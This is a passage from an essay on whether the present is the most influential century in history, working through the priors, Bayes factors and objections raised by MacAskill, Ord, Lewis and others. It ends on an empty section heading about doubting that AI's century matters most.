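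Many of MacAskill's objections turn on this distinction. He pointed out that under Laplace's rule the first person ever to live should think it 50% likely that they are the strongest person ever, even if they know that billions will follow. He also showed that the chances do not add up to one. Suppose there will be exactly three people. The first has a chance of 1/2. The second has a chance of 1/3 if the first was not the one, and the third has a chance of 1/4 if neither of the others was:

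1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4) = 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 = 3/4

But one of the three must be the most influential. Ord replied that he would not use the rule for superlatives in a population of known size, but would use it when the population's size is radically uncertain or when an early occurrence rules out later ones. Used that way, the missing quarter is the chance that the event happens to none of the three. The objection therefore holds against Laplace's rule as a prior for the hinge claim, but not as a prior for lock-in, which might never happen.

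Ord conceded that the step from lock-in to the hinge claim depends on whether anyone can affect the event, but he thought most people would accept that step. He argued that if the next century were humanity's last, it would be unsurprising if this century or the next were the most influential. MacAskill replied that lock-in may be likely in a century when nobody can affect it, while people at some other time can. In that case, a longtermist should save for that other time. Ord's 5% is therefore an upper limit on the probability of the hinge claim by this route, and it has to be multiplied by the chance that people can affect the event.

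Ord also thought that MacAskill's approach "proves too much", because it would leave almost no chance of extinction or permanent lock-in next century, even after considering the evidence. MacAskill, by contrast, found it extraordinary that almost everything about the fate of the universe would be settled at one point in time, that this would be happening now, and that hardly anyone would have noticed. He felt that "a rabbit is being pulled out of a hat" if some prior made this seem ordinary.

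### Start dates, sub-events and a quiet past

Laplace's rule also needs a starting date. MacAskill listed the information age, the industrial revolution, the beginning of civilization, and the origins of *Homo sapiens*, the genus *Homo* and mammals. For example, counting from the industrial revolution, about 2.5 centuries ago, gives a 22% chance of the event this century. Counting from the first civilizations, about 50 centuries ago, gives 2%, and counting from the first mammals, about two million centuries ago, gives 0.00005%.

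MacAskill thinks that a uniform prior handles this better. Your chance of being the funniest person in Scotland differs from your chance of being the funniest in Britain or in the world, but that is because these are different claims. Another commenter noted that a uniform prior needs an arbitrary end date as well as a start date. Ord's own answer was to measure time in lifetimes rather than years. Populations were so small for so long that moving the start date back hardly changes the number of people who have lived. This works for the early start dates on MacAskill's list but not for the late ones, because most people were born before the industrial revolution, and anyone who starts there still gets a much higher figure.

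The rule also gives the same probability to general and specific events if neither has ever happened. MacAskill compared the lock-in of *some* set of values with the lock-in of utilitarian, Kantian or fascist values. None of these has happened in 2,000 centuries, so each gets the same 1 in 2,002. But each specific lock-in is only one way the general one could happen, so they cannot all be as likely as it is. With 1,001 rival value systems, the chances of the specific lock-ins would add up to 50%, and with 2,002, some lock-in this century would be certain.

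Ord accepted this and, to fix it, suggested first estimating, for each kind of event, how long it would take for the chance of its happening to reach one half, as judged before seeing any history. The rule is then used only to update on each century in which the event doesn't happen.

Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, developed a method of this kind for a different question, the arrival of AI that can do any mental task as well as a person. He considered the main problem with Laplace's rule to be the 50% chance that it gives to the very first trial, which is much too high for most things that people try to do. His method lets the user choose that first chance. If it is 1/X, then in the simplest version the event has about an even chance of happening within the first X trials, and after n quiet trials its chance in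 the next one is:

1/(X + n)

Laplace's rule is the case X = 2. As an illustration, suppose 2,000 centuries have passed without lock-in. Then X = 2,000 gives a probability of 1 in 4,000, and X = 1,000,000 gives about 1 in a million. So the repair can produce Ord's number or MacAskill's, depending on how long one would have expected to wait for lock-in.

It also bears on an awkward question that Kiely put to Ord: how likely, on his prior, is it that the most influential century is already over? Ord answered that it was quite likely, and that this was a problem for his prior which MacAskill's did not have. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without the event is:

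1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 2,000/2,001 = 1/2,001

Ord thought that this "reflects poorly on the prior" but did not quite rule the prior out. The figure is for Laplace's rule, though, and the problem is less severe for the Jeffreys prior, which he prefers. The corresponding product for that prior is 1/2 × 3/4 × 5/6 × … × 3,999/4,000, which is 1.3%, or 1 in 79.

The figure of 1 in 2,001 also depends on counting in centuries. Counted in years, the chance of such a quiet past is 1 in 200,001, but the forecast for the next hundred years is still 1 in 2,001. In the forum discussion of his report, *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, Davidson similarly noticed that the choice of unit stops affecting the forecast only after so many trials that, under Laplace's rule, the event should almost certainly have happened already.

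MacAskill then argued that the uneventful past supports a lower estimate. If you are unsure which prior is right and give some weight to several, two thousand centuries without the event should shift weight away from Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys prior and towards a prior on which the event is extremely rare. Davidson treats rival priors the same way, giving each a starting weight and then adjusting the weights according to how well each predicted the failures so far.

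The table shows the size of the effect. The last column is for somebody who starts with equal confidence in the row's prior and in a fixed rate of one in a million per period. For Laplace's rule, 20 periods without the event reduce the odds on the rule from 1:1 to 1:21, which is a weight of 1/22. The rule gives the next period a chance of 1/22, so it contributes 1/22 × 1/22, or 1 in 484, to the overall chance. The fixed rate adds almost nothing.

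| Prior and clock | Chance of the event in the next period | Chance of no event so far | Chance in the next period after mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, 2,000 centuries | 1 in 2,002 | 1 in 2,001 | 1 in 800,000 |
| Jeffreys, 2,000 centuries | 1 in 4,002 | 1 in 79 | 1 in 240,000 |
| Laplace, 20 periods with equally many lifetimes | 1 in 22 | 1 in 21 | 1 in 480 |
| Jeffreys, 20 periods with equally many lifetimes | 1 in 42 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 380 |

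Ord had argued earlier that anyone who gave his prior a fair share of the weight would end up with a substantial probability. He then explained that he had meant mixing the forecasts *after* updating each prior on the quiet past, which would give about 2% in the third row. He acknowledged that it might be better to mix them before updating, which would "lessen or eliminate the effect".

Mixing the priors beforehand seems better, because how well a prior predicted the past is evidence about whether to trust it. But the result depends on which priors go into the mixture. With X = 20 on the clock of lifetimes, there is a 49% chance that the event would not have happened yet and a 2.5% chance that it happens in the next period, so the uneventful record counts very little against that 2.5% forecast. However, it is hard to say why anyone would have chosen 20 before looking at the record.

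Ord said he cared mainly about the weak version of his argument, that the prior should fall over time, rather than the strong version, that it should fall at the rate given by Laplace's rule. MacAskill agreed that earlier generations deserve more weight but disagreed about how much. Ord observed that the prior alone therefore can't settle whether the hinge claim is too unlikely for evidence to make it credible.

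### Whether the prior allows a large future

Ord noted that his prior resembles one implied by the astrophysicist Richard Gott's version of the Doomsday Argument. Gott assumes that we are equally likely to be at any point in the sequence of all humans. If so, there is a 50% chance that the number of people born after us will be at most the number who have lived already, about 100 billion.

A commenter saw a problem for longtermists in this prior. It makes high influence reasonably likely only because it makes a short future reasonably likely, and the chance of high influence over a vast future is still tiny. Ord replied that vast futures are large enough to offset their low probability. The chance that the total population will be more than k times the number of people so far is 1/k. Each tenfold increase in k therefore adds the same amount to the expected population, and since there is no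 largest k, the expected population is infinite.

The commenter compared this with the St Petersburg paradox, about a game whose expected winnings are infinite only because ever larger prizes make up for their ever smaller chances. Ord had already allowed that the result might be fragile, and any limit on the population does remove the infinity. If there can be at most a trillion trillion people (10^24), for example, the expected total is:

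100 billion × (1 + ln(10^24 ÷ 10^11)) = 100 billion × 30.9 ≈ 3.1 trillion

That is only about 31 times the number of people who have lived so far. The difficulty is greatest if the pivotal event is extinction. After a lock-in, the population could still become enormous, but then we would be exceptionally early among all the people who ever live, which is unlikely on Gott's assumption.

### Other priors from the discussion

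One commenter proposed averaging over several simple patterns that influence might follow over time: constant, steadily rising, steadily falling, or with a single peak or trough. Given a large future and the size of each generation, the commenter first guessed a 20% chance that the most influential moment was in the past, 1% that it would come in the next ten centuries, and 79% that it would come later. The commenter then raised the estimates to more than 50% for the past and 2% for the next ten centuries, because early actions can affect later times but not the reverse.

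If the ten centuries share the 2% equally, this one gets 0.2%, or 1 in 500. If this century is compared only with later ones, the figure rises to at least 0.4%. These guesses are far above MacAskill's 1 in 100,000 and far below Ord's 1 in 20. Ord liked the method but doubted that a uniform prior with an arbitrary end point deserved much credit for simplicity.

Another participant argued for an exponential prior. If you woke up tomorrow with no knowledge of the world except that the most important moment was still ahead, you would assign some probability to it coming within ten days. If you woke up in a hundred years, equally ignorant, you should assign the same probability. In continuous time, only an exponential distribution has this property. But the argument doesn't determine the distribution's average waiting time. The probability that the moment comes this century is about 1% if the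 average is 100 centuries, and about 1 in a million if it is a million centuries. Anyone who doesn't know the average has to spread their belief over many values, which brings back the problem that Laplace's rule was meant to solve.

Tobias Baumann, another commenter, considered possible trends in influence over time. Later people know more, which raises their influence, but there are also more of them, which lowers it. If one of these trends outweighs everything else, the most influential time is probably either the first generation or the last one before lock-in. The present is then unlikely to be the most influential time ever, unless lock-in is close. But if influence has been falling, the present may well be more influential than every later time. Baumann thought the chance of this was surely above 1 in 100,000 and arguably above 5%.

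The highest prior came from a later forum post that considered only which *future* century would be the most influential, and so started the count from zero. With no centuries observed, Laplace's rule gives this century a chance of 1/(0+2), or one half. This result depends entirely on the choice of unit. With decades, the next ten years would get one half and the coming century 91%. With millennia, the next ten centuries would together get one half. Although past centuries can't be changed, they are still evidence of how rarely such events happen, and restarting the count ignores that evidence.

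## How far evidence can raise a low prior

A low prior is only half of MacAskill's case against the hinge claim. The other half is that the evidence is too weak to overcome it. In 2019 he calculated that raising the claim's probability from 1 in 100,000 to 10% takes a Bayes factor of about 10,000. In his later chapter, MacAskill started from 1 in 100 million and needed about 10 million. The exact figures are slightly higher. In the first case, odds of 1 to 99,999 have to become odds of 1 to 9:

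99,999 ÷ 9 = 11,111

In the second case the same division gives 11.1 million. With the rounded factors, the posterior is 9.1% instead of 10%.

To show how large these numbers are, MacAskill notes that a randomized trial with a p-value of 0.05 gives a Bayes factor of about 3, under reasonable assumptions, and that a factor of 100 counts as "decisive" on a standard scale. The arguments for a time of perils or for value lock-in are informal and mostly concern future events, so they aren't based on data. They are rarely based on trends or well-understood mechanisms, and few outside critics have examined them closely. He therefore doubts that they deserve much more weight than one well-run trial, let alone three million times as much.

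The table illustrates how three Bayes factors would change four of the priors discussed so far. Each posterior is the Bayes factor divided by the sum of that factor and the prior odds against the claim. For example, a prior of 1 in 2,000 and a factor of 100 give a posterior of 100 ÷ (100 + 1,999), or 4.8%.

| Prior | Factor of 3 | Factor of 100 | Factor of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 0.000003% | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
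| 1 in 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.1% | 9.1% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.15% | 4.8% | 83% |
| 1 in 20 | 13.6% | 84% | 99.8% |

The rows concern different claims. The first is about being among the million most influential people, the second is about this being the most influential century, and the last two are about a pivotal event such as lock-in happening this century. Even so, the prior matters at least as much as the evidence. Someone who starts with a prior of 1 in 20 and has evidence no stronger than one marginal trial ends up more confident than someone who starts with a prior of 1 in 100,000 and has evidence a hundred times stronger than "decisive".

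### Comparing an argument to a clinical trial

A p-value of 0.05 means that a treatment with no effect would produce a result at least this extreme one time in twenty. The Bayes factor compares how likely this exact result is with and without a real effect, and it is well below 20 because a result that only just reaches the threshold is not very likely in either case. In a trial with an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, a result exactly on the threshold is 4.8 times as likely if the effect is real as if there is none, or 2.4 times if the effect could equally well have gone in the other direction. MacAskill's figure of 3 is reasonable, but it describes a trial that only just reached significance. If the same trial had produced a p-value of 0.001, the factor would have been between 100 and 200.

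The comparison with "three million times" the weight is misleading because Bayes factors multiply. Two independent marginal trials with a factor of 3 each give a combined factor of 9, and three give 27. Nine such trials are enough to pass 11,111. Passing 11.1 million takes fifteen, which is a lot of evidence but far less than three million trials would give.

Arguments for the hinge claim are hard to treat as independent, because they tend to share assumptions and many come from a small group of people who read one another's work. A second book that relies on the same premises as the first adds much less evidence than a second trial would.

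Very large factors are also common in everyday life. MacAskill compares a prior of 1 in 100 million to the chance of winning a lottery, but lottery winners readily believe they have won after checking their ticket a few times. Direct observation can easily overcome a low prior, but nobody can observe the next thousand centuries. Greg Lewis, who discussed the chapter with MacAskill on the forum, doubted that many people can accurately judge factors above 100 for anything they haven't directly observed.

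So the trial is a fair comparison for a single informal argument, which might well justify a factor of 3 or less, but it is a poor guide to how large a factor all the evidence together could justify.

### How often ordinary centuries seem pivotal

MacAskill's 2019 post reached a similar conclusion by another route. Suppose that people living at the real hinge would certainly see what looked like evidence of it. The Bayes factor then depends only on how often people in ordinary centuries would see such evidence too. If that happened in just one of the last hundred centuries, the rate of false alarms is 1%, and:

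Bayes factor = 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100

posterior = 100 ÷ (100 + 99,999) = 0.1%, or about 1 in 1,000

He thought 1% was conservative. People could have felt they were at the hinge during the lives of Moses, the Buddha, Christ or Muhammad, in the Reformation, at the start of the industrial revolution, or in the world wars. MacAskill's chapter adds an example from ancient China, where Li Si urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the rival states because "this is the one moment in 10,000 ages". If ten of the last hundred centuries had such a false alarm, the factor falls to 10 and the posterior to 1 in 10,000.

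Some commenters doubted that false alarms were so common. One suspected that most people in the past believed, correctly, that their world was static or cyclical whatever anyone did. Another replied that many periods have had sects that expected the end of the world, but the idea of accelerating progress is new and arose when progress began to accelerate. On this view, the rate of false alarms depends on whether people expect an AI-driven boom for the same reasons others joined such sects.

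People have also erred in the other direction. Lucretius and Isaac Newton both noticed how many inventions were recent and concluded that humanity was young, not that their own age was exceptional. MacAskill answered that such mistakes do not help the hinge claim, and he is right about the arithmetic. If people at the real hinge had only an even chance of noticing it, the factor would be 0.5 ÷ 0.01, or 50.

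A larger problem is that this calculation uses only the fact that a century *seems* pivotal. Bayes's rule requires people to use everything they know, and Li Si didn't know of any weapon that could threaten the whole species. If the evidence includes nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and rapidly improving AI, none of the hundred centuries before the twentieth produced a false alarm of that kind. Even after a hundred centuries without a false alarm, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 102 chance of one in the next century, so a record of this length can hardly support a factor much above 100.

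The ordinary centuries also include future ones, which vastly outnumber past ones on MacAskill's assumptions. People in the year 5000 may have more dangerous technologies than ours and equally good reasons to think their own century is decisive. The 1% is partly a guess about how often future centuries will seem decisive to the people living in them, since past centuries are a weak guide to that.

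### The card deck and faulty reasoning

MacAskill also thinks that people should be suspicious of their own reasoning when they seem to be living at the most influential time. Suppose someone deals out a pack of cards that you believe was shuffled, and the cards come out in a jumbled order. The prior probability of that exact order was 1 in 52!, or about 1 in 10^68, but you rightly believe what you see. If the cards instead come out in perfect order, suit by suit from two to ace, that order was just as improbable under a fair shuffle, but you now suspect that nobody shuffled the pack.

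MacAskill calls a claim of the second sort "fishy" because some other hypothesis, itself not wildly improbable, would make the observation likely. For instance, if one pack in a thousand goes unshuffled and is already in that order, the odds are about 10^65 to 1 in favor of this being such a pack.

For the hinge claim, the other hypothesis is that we are reasoning badly. MacAskill compares two products:

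P(bad reasoning) × P(apparent hinge if the reasoning is bad)

P(good reasoning) × P(apparent hinge if the reasoning is good)

He judges the first to be much larger. He would not have the same worry about an argument that this is the 1,047th most influential century, although a uniform prior makes that equally improbable. He names two biases that could make this century seem more influential than it is. Present events are more vivid than past or future ones, and people who want more action on extinction risk, himself included, have a motive to overstate the risk. He adds that people have a poor record of judging the long-run importance of events in their own time.

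Fishiness is largely the same consideration as the rate of false alarms. If bad reasoning would make 1% of ordinary centuries look like hinges, the Bayes factor is again 100. Anyone who has already used that figure should not lower the posterior again for fishiness.

The card example may also support a different conclusion. In the game, you never doubt that the cards are in perfect order. You stop believing that somebody shuffled them, the assumption that made the order so improbable. The matching assumption about history is that every century had the same chance of being the most influential. An apparent hinge is therefore a reason to doubt this uniform prior as well as the arguments for the hinge. Faulty reasoning is more like hearing about the perfect deal from a friend on a bad telephone line, when you might have misheard. Whether to doubt the prior or the arguments depends on how confident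 you were in each, and Ord's and Shulman's reasons for favouring early centuries are reasons not to be very confident in the uniform prior.

### Simulations as another explanation

Another possible explanation is that we live in a computer simulation. Our descendants might simulate the decisive period of their history far more often than other periods, much as historians study the industrial revolution more than fourth-century Indonesia. In 2019 MacAskill listed this as a separate argument against the hinge claim, and the forum user SoerenMind built a small model of it.

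The model has three possible causes of an apparent hinge: a real hinge, with a prior of 0.001; a simulation, with a prior of 0.1; and an argument that is convincing but wrong, with a prior of 0.01. Each would certainly produce the appearance. The priors add up to 0.111, so the posteriors are:

- real hinge: 0.001 ÷ 0.111 = 0.9%
- simulation: 0.1 ÷ 0.111 = 90%
- convincing but wrong argument: 0.01 ÷ 0.111 = 9%

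The apparent hinge makes every explanation about nine times as probable as before, and the hinge claim still ends up below 1%. (Adding the priors treats the three causes as mutually exclusive. If they can occur together, independently of one another, the hinge claim comes to 0.91%.)

SoerenMind offered these numbers as an example and invited readers to try their own. The result depends most on the simulation prior. Without the simulation hypothesis, the probability of the hinge claim rises to 0.001 ÷ 0.011, or 9.1%. The calculation also assumes that everyone in a simulation sees an apparent hinge. If that were true in only one simulation in ten, the hinge claim would have a probability of 4.8%. The hinge prior of 0.001 is 100 times MacAskill's own prior of 1 in 100,000, which would give a posterior of only 0.009%.

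One participant, a software engineer, gave the simulation hypothesis an extraordinarily low prior. MacAskill was reluctant to become much more confident in it, and preferred the more ordinary explanation that some of the arguments for the hinge claim are not very strong. Shulman pointed out that the hypothesis might not affect decisions much, because simulated people cannot shape the long-run future and most influence therefore still belongs to people who are not simulated. He said this might change if simulations were so numerous that they contained most of the value in history.

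### Life on one planet and fast growth

MacAskill does accept some evidence as strong, including the fact that everyone still lives on a single planet. If humanity settles the galaxy, almost everyone who ever lives will belong to a civilization spread over many worlds, which makes our situation very unusual. MacAskill suggests that living on one planet might also make us influential. One disaster could destroy everything, and any given sum of money is a larger share of total resources than it would be after we spread to other worlds. Anyone can also reach almost anyone else at once, whereas a message would take four years to reach the nearest star and 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. He thinks this should cause "a major update" in favour of the hinge claim.

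He then lists reasons not to overstate it. The chance of a large asteroid collision is only about 1 in 100 million per year, and such a collision probably wouldn't kill everyone. Ord attributes almost two thirds of this century's existential risk to misaligned AI, against which a second planet offers little protection. Most importantly, people may remain mainly on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years. For illustration, if the most influential century were certain to fall within this period and every century in it were equally likely, each would have a 1% chance in a 10,000-year period and a 0.1% chance in a 100,000-year period.

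MacAskill considers fast economic and technological progress the strongest argument for the hinge claim. The world economy grows by about 3.5% a year, which cannot continue for long on a cosmic timescale. Even at 2% a year, it would grow by a factor of about 10^86 over 10,000 years. The galaxy has roughly 10^67 atoms, so each atom would have to support 10^19 times today's world economy. Periods of fast progress are also plausible times for a hinge, because people work through the possible inventions faster and are more likely to come upon a decisive one.

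MacAskill concludes that anyone who thinks it even 10% likely that the most influential time is one of unusually high growth should give at least 10% to its falling within the 10,000 years around us. He doesn't divide this into centuries, but if the 10% is spread evenly:

10% ÷ 100 centuries = 0.1% per century

Given the historical record of false alarms, he thought the evidence could justify a Bayes factor of at most 100, which would raise a prior of 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000.

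The even spread is probably too cautious. Fast growth began only about 2.5 centuries ago, and if it continued at the present rate, in about 4,500 years there would have to be an economy the size of today's world economy for every atom. Fast growth may well end much sooner. MacAskill notes signs that growth is slowing in the richest countries and that the world's population may shrink. He concludes that people will stay on Earth for a long time, which weakens the single-planet argument. But slower growth strengthens the growth argument, because it leaves fewer fast-growing centuries to share the 10%. If there are only five, each gets 2%.

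He has two other reservations. Fast growth does not distinguish this century from the next few, and rapid change makes long-term plans less reliable, so longtermists might have less influence now than in calmer times. The first reservation is more serious, because a donor deciding whether to wait needs to compare this century with the next few.

The argument also differs in method from the rest of his case, which starts from a tiny prior and looks for a Bayes factor. Here he assigns 10% directly to a hypothesis about what sort of time is influential, then considers how many centuries are of that sort. Someone could do the same with the hypothesis that the most influential time is when people first build machines more capable than themselves. If the method is acceptable for growth, it is hard to see why it wouldn't be for AI.

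### Being the most influential century so far

MacAskill's belief that people today have more influence than anyone before them also bears directly on the posterior. Suppose there are N centuries in all, in random order of influence, and this one is number k. If it is the most influential of the first k, the chance that it is the most influential of all N is k/N. As an illustration, take 2,000 past centuries and the 100,000 centuries behind MacAskill's 2019 prior:

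2,001 ÷ 100,000 = 2%

So his own comparison with the past would raise the probability of the hinge claim from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50. The same reasoning applies to people. If 100 billion people have lived so far and a hundred trillion will ever live, someone known to be among the million most influential so far has a 0.1% chance of being among the million most influential ever. If a trillion trillion people will ever live, the chance is 1 in 10 trillion.

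These figures assume a random order, but MacAskill thinks there is a trend. He argues that people now have more influence than people did in 1600, 1920 or 1970, mainly because they have learned more about science and morality. They will presumably go on learning, so later people should have more influence still. If influence always rises, every century is the most influential so far, so the fact that ours is would be no evidence that later centuries will be less influential. Mogensen objects that MacAskill gives little evidence that influence was rising before our own time. If people in 1600 were no more influential than people in 1200, there is only one recent jump, which is weaker evidence of a continuing trend than a steady rise would be. The factor from this comparison therefore lies between 1, for a steady trend, and about 2,000, for a random order.

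### The missing posterior

In a footnote to the 2019 post, MacAskill put his posterior between 0.1% and 1%, and warned that this range "feels very made-up and very unstable". With a prior of 1 in 100,000, that range implies a total Bayes factor between 100 and 1,010.

The chapter gives several example priors but no posterior. It concludes only that the claim is "quite unlikely to be true", which could mean 1% or one in a million. In *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*, Ben Snodin regretted that MacAskill gave no real numbers, either for the full claim or for the version restricted to the next 1,000 years.

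Lewis had made the same complaint at greater length. He reasoned that a reader who took the chapter at face value would start from a prior of 1 in 100 million, raise it by a factor of less than 100, and end at no more than 1 in a million. He did not believe this was MacAskill's real view, and asked whether the central estimate was closer to 1 in a million or to 0.1%. MacAskill answered that it was 0.1%, because living early, on one planet and in a time of fast growth should together raise the prior enormously.

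The size of that update creates a problem for the rest of the argument. Moving from 1 in 100 million to 0.1% requires a factor of 100,000. If the arguments about particular dangers provide a factor of less than 100, the other considerations must provide a factor of more than 1,000, although the chapter describes them as "far from watertight". Lewis asked why informal considerations could take the claim more than halfway from an astronomically small prior to a substantial probability, while informal arguments about AI could not take it the rest of the way. MacAskill replied that Lewis's arguments were important and that he had made minor edits to the chapter, but did not expect them to satisfy Lewis.

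Lewis also pointed out that the priors in the chapter differ by a factor of ten billion, yet the posterior supposedly lies within a narrow range. He supposed that a central estimate of 0.3% could be wrong by a factor of 100,000 in either direction, with every power of ten equally likely. The odds on the hinge claim would then lie anywhere between about 3 in 100 million and 300 to 1, and would be better than even about a quarter of the time. Averaging the probability over this whole range gives:

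ln(301) ÷ ln(10^10) = 5.7 ÷ 23.0 = 25%

The wide range in this last step is an illustration that readers need not accept. But it shows that someone who is very unsure of a tiny probability cannot just report the middle of their range, because the few cases in which the claim is likely contribute most of the average.

Another participant made the related point that if you are 80% confident in a model on which the hinge claim is almost impossible, most of your belief in the claim has to come from the other 20%. If you give that 20% to Ord's prior of 1 in 20, the combined prior is 1%, and evidence with a factor of 11 raises it to 10%. The 1% is too high if humanity's quiet past counts against Ord's prior, as it probably should. But evidence with a factor of 100 raises even the mixed prior of 1 in 480, which accounts for that, to 17%.

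Lewis's most useful objection is that when people first hear an argument about AI or engineered pathogens, they already know that they live early in history, on one planet, in a fast-growing economy. MacAskill sets these facts aside to obtain his prior and then adds them back as evidence. Lewis thought this looked like a bait and switch, which MacAskill did not find entirely fair. The procedure is legitimate, but the argument about AI has to overcome only the improbability that remains once the facts are added back. If they bring the probability that this is the most influential century to roughly MacAskill's range of 0.1% to 1%, reaching 10% requires multiplying the odds by a further 11 to 111, which is equivalent to three to five marginal trials instead of fifteen.

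For the restricted claim, the gap is smaller still. Snodin supposes that resources can be passed on for at most 1,000 years, and that one 20-year period within that time is the right one to spend them in. The prior that we are now in that period is 20 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 50, and a Bayes factor of 5.4 is enough to raise it to 10%.

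## How a forecast of transformative AI enters the calculation

After MacAskill restated his prior, Shlegeris still objected that it is tiny mostly because living this early in history is unlikely, and that influence has little to do with it. If humanity has a vast future, everyone alive today is among the first 100 billion or so of an astronomical number of people, which is already extremely improbable. About a tenth of those 100 billion are alive now, so living in the most influential century is only about ten times as improbable as living this early. Someone who demands extraordinary evidence that this century is the most influential should therefore demand almost as much before believing that we live near the start of a long history. Shlegeris concludes that MacAskill's reasoning, if taken seriously, implies that the future is short, that we live in a simulation, or that we are badly confused.

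A commenter turned this into a calculation. Let 10^100 people live in all, let H be the 10 billion most influential of them, and let E be the earliest 100 billion. For a person picked at random:

P(H) = 10^10 ÷ 10^100 = 10^-90

P(E) = 10^11 ÷ 10^100 = 10^-89

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ P(E) = P(E given H) ÷ 10

The huge numbers cancel, so a future of 10^20 people would give the same result. The result depends on P(E given H), the chance that one of the most influential people lives early. An early person's chance of being among the most influential is 1% if P(E given H) is 10%, and 0.1% if it is 1%. MacAskill's range for the hinge claim also happens to be 0.1% to 1%.

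Shlegeris thinks people should estimate this chance as if they didn't know when they lived, and he expects it to be fairly high. When there were few humans, a volcanic eruption could have wiped them out. Once people have spread through the universe, they will live too far apart for any one disaster to reach them all. People may also develop technology that can destroy the world before they develop technology that can protect it.

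MacAskill accepted much of this. He agreed that our place in time is "sufficient for a very large update", although he thought the update smaller than Ord's prior implies. He also found it striking that living early raises the probability of the hinge claim much more than the familiar arguments about when AI will arrive do. But he denied assuming that early times are no more influential than late ones. His prior is about himself, before he knows when he lives, and he revises it dramatically when he learns that he lives in the early 21st century.

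MacAskill doubts that the revision goes far enough to justify spending money this century rather than next. Early people are more likely to live before any lock-in, but later people know more. If living early were enough, hunter-gatherers and medieval farmers should have had even more influence than we do. He thinks that selling a bag of oats today and using the money would do more good than giving the oats to an altruist in one of those periods, unless speeding up economic growth is extremely valuable.

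Another commenter was less sure, noting that a 50 kg bag of oats sells for about £6 now but was worth far more to a medieval farmer. That farmer could also have been the first person to write a case for animal welfare. The example proves little, but MacAskill's general point holds. About 2,000 centuries of human history are early in this sense, so we need a reason to single out the present one, and a forecast of transformative AI could be that reason.

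### From a forecast to a posterior

The following calculation is an illustration, not a published estimate. Suppose transformative AI arrives in exactly one of N centuries, and let c be the probability that that century is also the most influential. Before you know anything about when you live, the probability that AI arrives in your century is 1/N, and so is the probability that your century is the most influential. Now suppose that evidence raises the probability that AI arrives in your century to t, and bears on nothing else.

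Your century can then be the most influential in two ways. AI may arrive in it and make it so, which has a probability of t × c. Or AI may arrive in another century without making that one the most influential, and yours may happen to rank first among the remaining N − 1. Adding the two gives:

posterior = t × c + (1 − t) × (1 − c) ÷ (N − 1)

Setting t back to 1/N gives 1/N, as it should. With a million centuries, t = 50% and c = 15%:

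0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.85 ÷ 999,999 = 0.075 + 0.0000004 = 7.5%

For large N, the posterior is practically t × c. It is 7.54% with a thousand centuries and 7.5% with a hundred trillion. The choice between a prior of one in a thousand and one in a hundred trillion therefore hardly affects the answer, though it matters a lot elsewhere in the dispute.

Going from one in a million to 7.5% takes a Bayes factor of about 81,000, and raising t from one in a million to 50% takes a factor of a million. Most of that factor comes from ordinary observation. In nearly all of the million centuries, AI can't arrive, because nobody has built a computer yet or because AI came long ago. If AI arrives in the tenth century of computing, then anyone who sees computers but no transformative AI has already narrowed a million centuries down to ten, and t is about 10%. If it arrives in the second century of computing,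 t is about 50%. Forecasters only have to judge how long the wait is between the first computers and transformative AI, and no reasonable prior makes a short wait a one-in-a-million event.

The low prior can still affect the result through c. If the arrival of AI had no more to do with influence than any other event, c would be 1/N, and the posterior would be 1/N whatever the value of t. The result therefore depends on AI being a special kind of event. People can judge whether it is without knowing when they live, by asking how likely influence is to peak in the century when people invent machines more capable than themselves, whenever that is. The chances for all the centuries have to add up to one, so giving 15% to the century of AI leaves 85% for everything else that might happen in a million centuries. Some will find 15% too high and others too low, but the number of centuries doesn't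 show who is right.

### The limit on further updates

If people learn for certain that AI arrives this century, t becomes 1 and the posterior becomes c. Before the news, the posterior was at least t × c. The news therefore multiplies it by at most:

c ÷ (t × c) = 1/t

Someone whose t is already 50% can at most double their probability for the hinge claim, in this example from 7.5% to 15%. Someone at 10% could multiply it by up to ten, and someone at 80% by up to 1.25. Raising t from 50% to 75% would multiply that probability by 1.5.

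Bad news has a much larger effect. If people learned that AI will *not* arrive this century, the posterior would fall to 0.85 ÷ 999,999, or less than one in a million. (The formula leaves out every other reason to think this century special, such as nuclear weapons or fast growth, so the real fall would be smaller.)

The same inequality can test whether a person's beliefs are consistent. The posterior is at least t × c, so c is at most the posterior divided by t. Someone who gives the hinge claim 0.1% and sees a 50% chance of transformative AI this century must put c at 0.2% or less, which means being at least 99.8% sure that the century in which AI arrives is not the most influential one. If t were 10%, they could put c as high as 1%.

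The limit applies only to evidence about whether AI arrives. Evidence about AI's effects on the world could change c, which could multiply the posterior by much more than two.

### Doubting the forecast

MacAskill can resist the conclusion by doubting t, because he distrusts people's judgement of how much a new technology will matter in the long run.

However, general distrust of forecasts lowers the posterior only in proportion to that distrust. If there is a 50% chance that the AI forecasts are worthless, and t would be almost zero in that case, the posterior falls from 7.5% to 3.75%. Lowering it to 0.1% this way requires being 98.7% sure that the forecasts are worthless.

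The low prior could itself justify that much distrust only if false alarms were spread over the whole of history, but they are confined to the period when people are waiting for AI. Nobody before the computer had evidence like ours, and nobody will expect AI to arrive after it has come. If 1% of a million centuries had a false alarm, there would be about 10,000 false alarms for one real arrival, and t would be about 0.01%. A t of 50% amounts to one false alarm for each real arrival, which is a modest claim if the wait lasts only a few centuries.

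MacAskill has since changed his mind about t. In a 2025 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. He had been informally comparing the "outside view", which starts from stable trends and the improbability of living at a crucial time, with the "inside view", which works from the mechanisms behind the trends. He thought the inside view had done better on the early spread of Covid-19, the timing of vaccines, the growth of solar power and progress in AI.

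He added that the next five to ten years are special in one respect, because investment in AI can grow from a tiny share of the economy to a large one only once. He also acknowledged that superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, do not share many of his new views. He gave no new probability for the hinge claim in that exchange. If his c stayed the same, the probability should have risen roughly in proportion to t.

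### Doubting that AI's century matters most

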